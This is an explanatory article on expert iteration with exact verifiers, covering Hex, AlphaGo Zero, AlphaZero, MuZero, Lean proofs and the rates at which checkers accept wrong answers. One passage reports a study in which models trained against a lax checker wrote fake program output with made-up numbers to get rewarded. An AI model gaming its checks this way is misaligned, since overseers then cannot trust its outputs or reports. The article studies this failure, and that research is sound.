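# Expert iteration with exact verifiers in games and formal theorem proving

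## How a model learns from its own checked solutions

Expert iteration trains a machine-learning model on solutions it has found itself. The model searches for solutions to a set of problems, a separate program checks them, and those that pass become training data for the next version. The name comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which tried the method on the board game Hex. Programs that play Go, play chess or prove mathematical theorems have since learned in much the same way.

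Games and formal theorem proving both have an exact verifier, which is a mechanical check that follows fixed rules. The rules of Go determine who won a finished game. A proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs, determines whether a proof is valid. Neither check needs a human who already knows the answer, so the model's training data can include solutions that no one has written down.

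The loop has four steps:

1. The model attempts each problem with extra search. It looks many moves ahead, or writes dozens of proofs where it would normally write one.
2. The verifier checks the results.
3. The training program keeps what passes and throws the rest away.
4. The model trains on what is left, and the loop starts again, usually with harder problems.

A model can improve by training on its own solutions because many tries often solve a problem that one try usually doesn't. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving a certain problem on each try. In ten independent tries, it has about a two in three chance of producing at least one correct solution, which a reliable check can identify. After training on that solution, the model may need only one or two tries, which leaves more tries for harder problems.

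Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a small version of this loop for a model that writes Rust programs and proofs that the programs meet their specifications. The model makes ten attempts at each specification. The loop keeps at most one passing program per specification and retrains the original model, not the latest one, on the collection so far. Then a second model writes new specifications and the next round begins.

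### Search and the networks that guide it

The simplest kind of search is to write many attempts and check each one. Games allow a better kind, because a program can evaluate a position before the game ends. It does this with two networks, or two parts of one network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from the position.

Monte Carlo tree search uses both networks to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations over many passes. Each pass starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest sum Q + U, a rule set out in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). Q is the average value that earlier passes found for that move. U is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability under the policy network and shrinks as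 the search tries them more often. When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the value network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the averages along the path. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of positions examined before the search chooses a move.

Suppose the policy network gives an obvious capture 60% and a quiet king move 10%. The search tries the capture first, finds that it loses a rook four moves later, and sends 700 of its 800 passes through the king move. The share of passes each move received is now a better policy than the network's original one, so it becomes the training target. After training, the network should give the king move about 87% before any search. The value network trains alongside it to better estimate who will win.

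*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that search finds strong actions in one position but learns nothing that transfers to another, while a neural network generalises across positions. The network reduces the computation the search needs, and improves by imitating the search's actions, which are better than its own.

### What a proof assistant does

In a proof assistant the statement and the proof are both pieces of code. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, the proof assistant that most recent provers use. It is a version, with different names, of a first example in Imperial College London's *Formalising Mathematics*:

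```
theorem wet_street (Rain Wet : Prop)
    (h : Rain) (rule : Rain → Wet) : Wet := by
  apply rule
  exact h
```

The first two lines are the statement. `Rain` and `Wet` are any two propositions, `h` is the assumption that it is raining, and `rule` is the assumption that rain makes the street wet. The goal, after the last colon, is that the street is wet. The remaining lines are the proof, and each contains one tactic, a command that changes what is left to prove. `apply rule` replaces the goal `Wet` with `Rain`, because `Rain` implies `Wet` by `rule`. `exact h` then proves `Rain` using the assumption `h`. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the proof. If the proof had started with `exact h`, Lean would have returned an error, because `h` is a proof of `Rain` and the goal was `Wet`.

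All this applies quite directly to tree search for proofs. The list of open goals corresponds to the position in a game, and a tactic corresponds to a move. The value network estimates the chance of finishing the proof.

Lean's tactics are programs, some of them large, and large programs have bugs. According to Lean's reference manual, a faulty tactic cannot make the system certify something false, because every tactic has to produce a fully spelled-out proof, which a small core program called the kernel checks. In practice, a validation tool also compares the finished file with the original statement. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as rejecting assumptions that the prover has added and placeholders for missing steps.

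### Sound checks, complete checks, and what they cover

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong solution, and complete if it never rejects a right one. The result of a finished game of Go is both sound and complete. A proof checker is sound but in practice not quite complete, since a correct proof can exceed the time limit. Verus, the verifier in Wilf and colleagues' system, is also sound but incomplete. Because it rejected some correct programs, they trained only on accepted programs and avoided methods that make a model less likely to produce its rejected attempts.

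Weaker checkers make different kinds of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation. Unit tests, which run a program on a handful of sample inputs, mostly err by accepting incorrect programs. Language models acting as judges also tend to accept wrong answers. One of them wrongly accepted 33.6% on a standard set of competition problems, where a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers.

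Soundness in this sense applies only to the solution, not to the problem statement or the choice of which problem to attempt next. A proof assistant will certify a proof of a formal statement even if the statement does not match what its author meant. Wilf and colleagues' system handles solutions, problem statements and problem choice with very different strictness. Verus guarantees that a program meets its specification. The system tests only the form of the specifications themselves, and on average 47.7% of the newly written ones passed. It does not check whether a specification describes a program anyone would want. It bases problem choice on the pass rate, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. A problem counts as easy at 80% or above, hard below 20%, and impossible at zero. The second model receives labelled examples and a request for new problems at each level.

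A pass rate depends on the model and how much computation it is allowed, as well as on the problem. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised the maximum length of one model's answers from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), the share of the same problems that counted as hard fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Games are simpler in this respect because the rules define one fixed problem, and a copy of the current model is an opponent of about the right strength.

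### Why false acceptances matter more on hard problems

Suppose a share p of a model's attempts at a problem is correct and every correct attempt passes the check. Suppose also that a share f of the wrong attempts passes. The accepted attempts then make up p + f(1 − p) of the total, and the wrong share among them is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

Here is what that gives for 10,000 attempts and a checker that lets through one wrong attempt in a hundred:

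| Correct attempts (p) | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share, f = 1% | Wrong share, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | about 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | about 8% | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | about 50% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | about 91% | 0 |

Every row has the same checker, and only the share of correct attempts changes. A loop that moves on to harder problems as the model improves keeps that share low by design. To hold the wrong share at 10%, f can be as high as 11% when half the attempts are correct, but it has to be about one in 9,000 when only 0.1% are.

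More search doesn't make an accepted solution more likely to be correct. At p = 0.1% and f = 1%, the first accepted solution comes after about ninety attempts and is wrong about nine times in ten. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming tasks checked by unit tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match the accuracy of a single answer from a strong one, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong.

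Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derived the same formula and then checked for the effect by hand. A model wrote up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and an answer-matching program checked them. Three mathematicians then re-examined 100 accepted answers from each of three groups of problems, sorted by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. Of the accepted answers, 28% were wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. The error rate rose as predicted, but more slowly than it would with a constant f, so f probably varied with the problem.

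Wrong rejections do much less damage than wrong acceptances. If a verifier rejects half of the correct attempts, the ratio of wrong to right among the accepted ones doubles. With a sound verifier that ratio stays at zero, and the system only has to search twice as much to collect the same number of proofs. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) prove a general version of this in *NOVA*. In their model of the loop, a system eventually finds every item in a finite body of knowledge if it keeps what it has found, continues to generate each missing item with enough probability, accepts correct items at some minimum rate, and never accepts a wrong one. The verifier can reject some correct items without preventing this. The paper also describes a "contamination trap", in which a fixed rate of false acceptance lets in more errors than discoveries as the easy finds run out.

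### Where the formula's assumptions fail

One possible objection is that wrong solutions that pass the check don't matter, because repeated rounds remove most of them. Even at p = 1%, when 99% of the attempts are wrong, half of the accepted ones are right. A model that learned to reproduce the accepted attempts exactly would go from 1% correct to 50%, and one more round would take it to 99%.

The objection is right about errors that fall at random. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning, a related training method that makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. In their simplified model, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up, as long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones. Their experiments on Python programming showed the predicted switch from learning to unlearning at the point where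 correct and wrong answers pass equally often.

The calculation in which the loop recovered assumed f = 1% in both rounds, but few checkers err at random. A test suite gives the same wrong program the same verdict every time. The wrong half of the accepted solutions therefore consists of errors that pass the tests, and if the model has learned to reproduce them, they will all pass again. On that problem, f rises from 1% to 100% in a single round, and half of the accepted solutions are still wrong.

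Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately produced this in reinforcement learning on sums with decimals. When the checker also accepted answers that were merely close, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, and true accuracy stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing fake program output with made-up numbers, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Such wrong acceptances can be very rare at the start of a run. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the wider literature that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

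The formula also treats attempts as independent. In practice, attempts at the same problem resemble each other, and a model prone to a particular mistake will make it repeatedly. The percentages in the table then hold on average across many problems, but the accepted solutions to any one problem may be all correct or all wrong.

The formula doesn't cover the case where no attempt is correct. A sound check then passes nothing, so there is nothing to train on. (Anything an unsound check accepted would be wrong.) Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model the task of finding a route through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, which it never managed. Its success rate stayed at zero under four training methods, three of them meant to help when successes are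 rare. Adding an equal number of easier networks, with five branches of five nodes each, allowed the model to learn the hard task too. But when the added networks had only two branches, the model learned to look down two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten.

How much of the continued improvement in systems built on this loop comes from the exactness of the check, and how much from the search and the supply of suitable problems? And how much can the loop improve a model when the check is sometimes wrong, or when there isn't one?

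## Expert iteration in the board game Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on any empty cell of a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Black wins by joining the north and south edges with an unbroken chain of stones, White wins by joining east and west, and one of them always succeeds.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber applied expert iteration to Hex on a 9×9 board. They call the tree search the expert and the neural network the apprentice. The expert searches positions from the apprentice's games against itself, the apprentice trains on the results, and the new apprentice guides the next searches. The method does not need a strong player at the start, since the first expert was a plain Monte Carlo tree search with no network, at 10,000 visits per move.

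### How the expert divides its visits

At each step down the tree, the expert takes the move a with the highest score:

r(a)/n(a) + c·√(ln N / n(a)) + w·π(a) / (n(a) + 1)

Here n(a) is the number of visits the move has had, r(a) is how many of them ended in a win, N is the number of visits to the position as a whole, and π(a) is the apprentice's probability for the move. The first term is the move's win rate so far, the second gives rarely visited moves another chance, and the third is the network's bonus. Anthony, Tian and Barber set c to 0.05 and w to 100. (Their program also blended in a quick, rough estimate that credits a move with the results of games in which the player made it later on.)

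When the search reaches a new position, it uses a simple default rule to pick moves for both sides until one wins, so each visit ends in a win or a loss.

### From visit counts to training labels

Suppose three moves are worth considering, and the apprentice gives the worst of them by far the highest probability. The numbers below are invented, but they fit the formula after 10,000 visits.

| Move | Apprentice's probability | Games won in search | Visits | Share of visits |
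|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 360 | 3.6% |
| B | 10% | 62% | 6,780 | 67.8% |
| C | 30% | 61% | 2,860 | 28.6% |

Before any visits, the bonus is 60 for A, 30 for C and 10 for B. These bonuses are far larger than any win rate, so about the first hundred visits roughly follow the apprentice's probabilities. After that, the win rates mostly determine which moves are visited. By the end, A still has a bonus of about 0.17, which lifts its score to roughly the level of the other two, while B and C have almost no bonus left. If the win rates are right, a player who picked moves with the apprentice's original probabilities would win 51.5% of the time from here, compared with 61% for one who picked them in proportion to the visits.

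The apprentice can train on the move this search chose, with a label of 100% for B and zero for every other move, or on the whole distribution of visits. Anthony, Tian and Barber found that networks trained on the visit distribution played better than those trained on the chosen move, and about as well as the search they had imitated.

The table suggests why. Suppose two apprentices both give B 60%, but one gives C 35% and A 5%, while the other gives A 35% and C 5%. If the training label is the chosen move alone, both have the same loss, −ln π(B) = 0.51, even though the apprentice that prefers A to C will lose more games. The loss for the visit distribution averages −ln π over all the moves, weighted by their share of visits. It is 0.75 for the apprentice that prefers C and 1.24 for the one that prefers A. The visit distribution is also a steadier label. B and C are nearly equal, so a slightly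 different search might have chosen C, which would change the chosen-move label completely but the visit shares much less.

### Results against REINFORCE and MoHex

Anthony, Tian and Barber compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that does not learn from search. REINFORCE scores moves only by who won the game, so it treats a good move in a lost game as a bad one and needs a great many games to average out such errors. Expert iteration has a separate label for every position it searches.

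Expert iteration and REINFORCE both started from the same network, trained to imitate the plain search. The first player has a large advantage in Hex, so each match consisted of two games from every possible opening move, with the networks swapping colours. Expert iteration in two large rounds, of 291,276 and 231,012 labelled moves, produced a network that won 74.7% of its games against the best REINFORCE network. An online version, which started with 40,176 labelled moves and added 3,240 per round, won 84.4%. It isn't clear that small rounds are better in themselves, since the large ones may have been too large.

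One of the paper's conference reviewers couldn't see how expert iteration differed from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had also used Monte Carlo tree search. The difference is that AlphaGo used the search to help it play, but not to label training data for its policy network. That network learned from 30 million positions in human games and then by REINFORCE.

In these matches, the networks played without search. Another reviewer asked whether the expert improved too, and pointed out that a search guided by a network takes longer per visit, so a comparison at equal visits favors the guided search.

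The published version of the paper partly answers this. It also trains the network to estimate values, which adds a fourth term to the score, equal to 0.75 times the average estimate over the positions searched below the move. Both the apprentice and the expert became stronger with value estimates.

The final program played 162 games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion that also uses tree search, and won 59.3% of them. The program made 10,000 visits per move and MoHex made 100,000. MoHex was slightly below full strength because it ran without the solver it uses in tournaments to look for proofs that a position is won. An early version of the paper misidentified the opponent as MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11×11 board, enough to win about four games in five against version 1.0. Anthony, Tian and Barber later corrected the error. They concluded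 that their program was competitive with the best search programs, but could not say whether it was better, particularly on the larger boards that tournaments use.

### What expert iteration takes from imitation learning

If a network learns to copy an expert only from positions that the expert reached, its first mistake may lead to a position unlike any it was trained on, where it makes more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's positions can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own play. For an error rate of 1% and 40 moves, that is 16 mistakes, rather than the 0.4 expected if the error rate stayed at 1%.

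In their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the current learner plays and the expert labels the positions the learner reaches. The next round of training uses these together with all the earlier data. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train a learner to steer in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and to play *Super Mario Bros.*, with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

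Online expert iteration collects data much as DAgger does, adding positions from the apprentice's own games to a growing dataset. But DAgger needs someone to supply a good expert, and that expert is fixed, so a learner that copies it perfectly has nothing more to gain. In expert iteration, the search gets stronger as the apprentice improves, which gives the apprentice something new to copy in the next round.

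Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018) analysed this kind of loop in *Dual Policy Iteration*. The gain they guarantee per round is the expert's lead over the current apprentice plus any further lead the new apprentice takes over the expert, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Older methods without a search have only the second kind of gain. The analysis assumes that the network can represent what the expert does, and it implies that progress can stop if the search no longer finds anything better than what the network already plays.

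Search seems to matter more during training than during play. Hamrick and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched search on and off for different purposes in MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game. Across Atari games, puzzles, simulated robots and 9×9 Go, search helped most in computing training targets and generating data.

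### When search improves on the network

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of an improvement, in which the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every position and better from at least one. If the exact value of every move under the old policy is known, shifting probability towards the higher-valued moves guarantees an improvement. *Policy Gradient Search* describes expert iteration as an approximate version of that procedure which looks several moves ahead instead of one.

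The guarantee does not hold when the values are estimated. Suppose 80 moves each win half their games, one more wins 55%, and the search tries each of them 25 times. By luck alone, the best-looking of the 80 will show a win rate of about 74%, usually higher than the measured rate of the better move. If the network already preferred the better move, the search has made its choice worse. A real tree search returns to the leading moves and corrects many such errors if it has enough visits. Oren and colleagues got better results in 9×9 Go and chess with a rule that discounts a move's apparent advantage when its estimate is uncertain.

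The number of visits also limits how good a label the visit counts can be. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, whose selection rule is a close relative of the one used for Hex. They showed that its visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a)·q(a) − λ·KL(π, y).

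The first part is the average value of the moves under the search's estimates q. The second penalizes moving away from the network's policy π (KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). The penalty's weight λ falls roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so the longer the search runs, the more its result depends on q rather than π.

Visit shares approximate the best policy y poorly in short searches. If y stays the same during the search, no visit share is off by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), for k legal moves and N visits. On an empty 9×9 board, with 81 legal moves, this bound is less than one percentage point after 10,000 visits but 61 points after 50. With five visits, every share is a multiple of a fifth, a strong move found on the last visit has hardly any weight, and most moves have no visits. Grill and colleagues trained on the exact solution y instead,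 and also used it in the search and in play. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, this made little difference at 50 visits but a large difference at five.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a short search makes play worse even though every value it finds is correct. A network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the last one wins. Sampling a move from these probabilities wins 20% of the time, but a search that examines only the two most probable moves and plays the better one never wins.

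They solve this by choosing at random which moves to examine. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability and examines the moves with the highest totals. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so the move with the highest total is exactly a random draw from the network's policy. The program then adds a bonus that rises with each examined move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total. The bonus can only change the choice to a move of higher value, so on average the result is at least as good as the network alone. In the example, two visits include the winning move 49% of the time.

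In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer visits per move, but with the Gumbel method it learned reliably with two. The two versions did about equally well on the 19×19 board with 400 visits per move, so ordinary visit counts are reasonable training labels when the search is long enough. The Gumbel method guarantees that search improves the policy, provided the values are correct. Such a guarantee is still unusual, because most variants of tree search are heuristics, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

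### Exact results and estimated labels

In Hex the values are never quite correct. The rules determine exactly who won each game that the search plays out, but that result is for only one sequence of moves, most of them picked by the default rule. With perfect play, every Hex position is a certain win for one side or the other, so the true value of move A in the table is either 0 or 1, while the 45% only records how often the search won after playing it.

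Move A might even be the only winning move. If it wins only when followed by a dozen precise moves that the search seldom finds, the expert will give it only 3.6% of the visits, and training will steer the apprentice away from it. The training loop had no solver like MoHex's, which could sometimes prove which move wins, so nothing would reject that label. By contrast, a theorem prover that trains on complete proofs imitates proofs that the checker has accepted. Finished games do provide exact results for training a value network, as they later did for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero's move labels also came from search.

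Later rounds can correct such a mistake. If the apprentice learns those precise moves from other positions, it will guide the search through them, and A's win rate will rise. But the apprentice has also learned to give A a low probability, which reduces A's bonus. The search therefore visits A less often, making the mistake harder to correct. Because the online version keeps its old data, the wrong label also stays in the training set even after the expert changes its choice.

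## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: value estimates trained on final results

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned entirely from games against itself. Its policy network learned to match the share of visits a tree search gave each move, much as the Hex apprentice did. Its value network learned to predict the game's final result, which the rules determine exactly. AlphaZero soon applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

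### How AlphaGo Zero trains

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with random weights and no human games. A single network outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and +1, where +1 means that the player to move is certain to win. Before every move in self-play, the program runs a search of 1,600 visits. At each step down the tree, the search takes the move a with the highest Q + U, which here is

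Q(a) + k·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

P(a) is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant. As in the Hex formula, n(a) is the number of visits to the move and N is the number of visits to the position. Because the bonus grows with √N, the search eventually tries a neglected move again.

Unlike the Hex expert, AlphaGo Zero does not play new positions out to a win or a loss, so its search consists of the network's own estimates unless it gets deep enough to reach the end of a game. Final results have their main effect afterwards, when the program labels every position in the finished game with z. This is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then reduces the loss

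(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. If v is 0.4, it is 0.36 after a win and 1.96 after a loss.
- π is the list of visit shares from the search, and p is the network's list of probabilities for the same moves. The term −π·log p is the loss that the Hex apprentice used for visit shares.
- θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. Multiplied by c, which is 0.0001, it discourages large weights and so makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

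The value network is trained to minimize squared error, so its best possible estimate for a position is the average result of the program's own games from there. If the player to move wins seven of the ten games that pass through the position and loses three, the average squared error is smallest at v = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

AlphaGo Zero also used results to choose which network would generate the games. A new network took over only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continually. It also added draws as an outcome, with z = 0, because chess and shogi have them.

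### Training runs and matches

The table lists the two AlphaGo Zero runs and three AlphaZero runs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) first reported the AlphaZero runs.

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
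| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero (short run) |

AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program. AlphaZero's training times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated its training games.

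The 2018 journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported longer matches. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

Search remained important during play. The network from the long AlphaGo Zero run had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching.

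### What the final result verifies

Like the result of a Hex playout, z correctly records who won one game, but the other player might have won with best play. If a player with a winning position blunders near the end and loses, z labels every earlier position in that game as lost for that player, including those that were theoretically won.

Both programs assigned z in some games before the rules had decided the result. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned when its search value fell below a threshold, so the label for those games depended on its own estimate. It played 10% of games to the end regardless, and used them to keep the share of resignations that came in winnable games below 5%. AlphaZero cut off chess and shogi games that ran too long and labelled them as draws.

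The alternative to z is a bootstrapped target, a label computed from the model's own estimates. The simplest kind labels a position with the estimated value of the best position the player can move to.

A simple example is a three-move game in which White moves from position A to B, Black moves from B to C, and White makes the last move. The first two moves are forced, but at C White can choose between a winning move and a losing one. With best play, White wins from all three positions, so White's true chance of winning is 1 in each. An untrained network estimates this chance as 0.3 at A, 0.2 at B and 0.1 at C.

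Suppose the network learns every label perfectly, and each round of training computes new labels from the previous round's estimates. In the middle column of the table, the score of the finished game comes from the rules. In the right-hand column, the network estimates that score too, and gives White 0.1 whichever move White made.

| Estimates at A, B, C | Rules score the finished game | Network scores the finished game |
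|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| After round 1 | 0.2, 0.1, 1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| After round 2 | 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| After round 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

In the middle column, the correct value moves back one position per round. The estimate at A gets worse twice before it becomes correct, because until then it copies errors from later positions. In the right-hand column, the estimates end up agreeing with each other, but all of them are wrong. Further training changes nothing because every label now equals the estimate it is supposed to correct.

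Training on final results is faster if White plays well. One game in which White finds the winning move is enough to label all three positions as wins. But if White finds it in only 30% of games, the labels average 0.3 at every position. The bootstrapped label for C avoids this problem because it uses the value of the better of the two moves, whichever one White played.

AlphaZero's search would find a win one move away. The network would then learn to play it, and later games would end with the right result. This correction is much slower when the win takes thirty precise moves.

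Neither kind of label helps with a position that never comes up in self-play. Suppose White could also end the game at A with a draw, worth 0.5. If B were valued at 0.2, White would always take the draw, and self-play would never produce a label for B or C. AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and by sampling each of the first 30 moves of a game in proportion to its visit count in the search.

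### Bootstrapped targets in practice

The usual argument for training on final results is that they are unbiased. The usual objection, which *A0C* (2018) makes, is that they are also very noisy, because one result depends on every later move in the game. *A0C* adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions such as steering, and trains the value network on the search's estimate instead.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compared the two approaches in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where a perfect solver can compute the true value of any position. One program learned from the same kind of bootstrapped labels as in the three-move game and used no tree search in training. The other was a version of AlphaZero that used between 32 and 512 visits per move. Both trained on the same number of positions.

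The bootstrapped program learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 visits, and its lead grew during training. All 20 of its runs in each game were stable, which was unexpected because bootstrapping with a neural network can make the estimates diverge. Boige and colleagues suggest that errors partly cancel in two-player games because an overestimate for one player is an underestimate for the other, but they have not tested this explanation.

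The labels may not account for the whole difference. The bootstrapped program also played a random move 30% of the time, so it trained on different positions. Those random moves would have made labels based on final results unreliable, but they do little harm to a label that depends only on the best available move.

More accurate values did not always mean stronger play. Searching only one move ahead, the bootstrapped program clearly beat the 512-visit AlphaZero in Hex and narrowly lost to it in Connect Four. It was weaker than MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program, in Othello and 9×9 Go, but MiniZero became stronger when its search used the bootstrapped program's values. Boige and colleagues have not tested the bootstrapped program on chess or full-size Go.

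Both programs received the true outcome whenever a move ended the game (middle column of the table), so this result doesn't show that a program can learn without an exact check. Boige and colleagues note that if every position is updated in every round, such labels give every position its correct value within as many rounds as the longest game has moves. That guarantee depends on the rules scoring the end of the game.

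Many programs mix the two kinds of label. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) uses a standard formula for this, which for a board game comes down to

label(t) = (1 − λ)·(search value at t + 1) + λ·label(t + 1),

with all values from one player's point of view. The label for the last position is the result itself. Setting λ to 1 gives the final result everywhere, and setting it to 0 gives the next position's search value. In the three-move game, with λ = 0.5, a White win and the untrained estimates as search values, the labels are 1 at C, 0.55 at B and about 0.38 at A. Even A, two moves earlier, gets some of the true result from a single game.

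A program that stops a game before the end has to estimate the result. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tests such estimates by playing some of the stopped games to the end. It uses the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability, where lower is better. Early in training, a fresh search at the cut-off scored 0.444, hardly better than the 0.491 from a simple count of the pieces. Later, the search scored 0.193 and the piece count 0.388. Bootstrapped labels are therefore least accurate early in training, when the network has most to learn.

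### Getting more from each game

A 200-move game provides up to 200 different labels for training the policy network, but only one result, repeated 200 times, for training the value network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes two ways to address this shortage of value labels in KataGo, an open-source Go program.

KataGo plays more games for the same amount of computation by searching thoroughly on only a quarter of its turns. At first it used 600 visits on those turns and 100 on the others, and only the thorough searches became training data. Shorter test runs without this method needed about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength.

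KataGo also learns more from each result. The winner in Go depends on the score, and the score depends on who owns each point of the board at the end. KataGo's network predicts all three. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, z records only the loss, while the ownership labels show that the error was in that corner. Without the ownership and score labels, KataGo needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. These labels are as exact as z and have the same limit, since they describe only the end of the game that the program played.

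Another way to get more results is to play shorter games. Go-Exploit, the method in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), starts many games from positions that earlier games or searches reached. In Connect Four it completed over 323 games per training step, compared with 147 for AlphaZero. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) also chooses where games start and keeps the final result as the value label.

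### MuZero

AlphaZero needs the rules during search to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three uses of the rules with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained this model to predict only what the search uses, namely the move probabilities, the value and any reward. The model's internal states need not correspond to real board positions, and a search can continue past the end of a game.

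MuZero still plays real games under the exact rules. The rules determine which moves are legal in the current position, and the game's final result is the value label. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, the learned model also worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, although searches during training took only a tenth of a second. The search can therefore use an approximation of the rules if real games supply the results.

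Atari games gave MuZero a different problem. They can last for 108,000 frames, and points come throughout. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore used a partly bootstrapped label:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

The u's are the rewards that the program received over the next n steps, ν is the search's estimate of the rewards after that, and γ, which is 0.997, makes later rewards count for slightly less. MuZero set a new record across the 57 games. Longer searches helped much less than in Go, with little gain beyond about 100 visits, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

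A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network and replaces their labels. This addresses a weakness of the online Hex program, which kept its early labels even after its search had begun to choose different moves.

### Comparisons with perfect play

An endgame tablebase lists the result with best play for every chess position with only a few pieces left, so it can show whether a player could have done better. The result of a self-play game can't show this. Haque, Wei and Müller used a tablebase in *On the Road to Perfection* (2022) to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

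They tested a weak network, from just after the start of training, and a strong one. Each chose moves with and without a search of 400 visits. The table gives the share of positions in which the program made a mistake. Each side has a king as well as the piece named.

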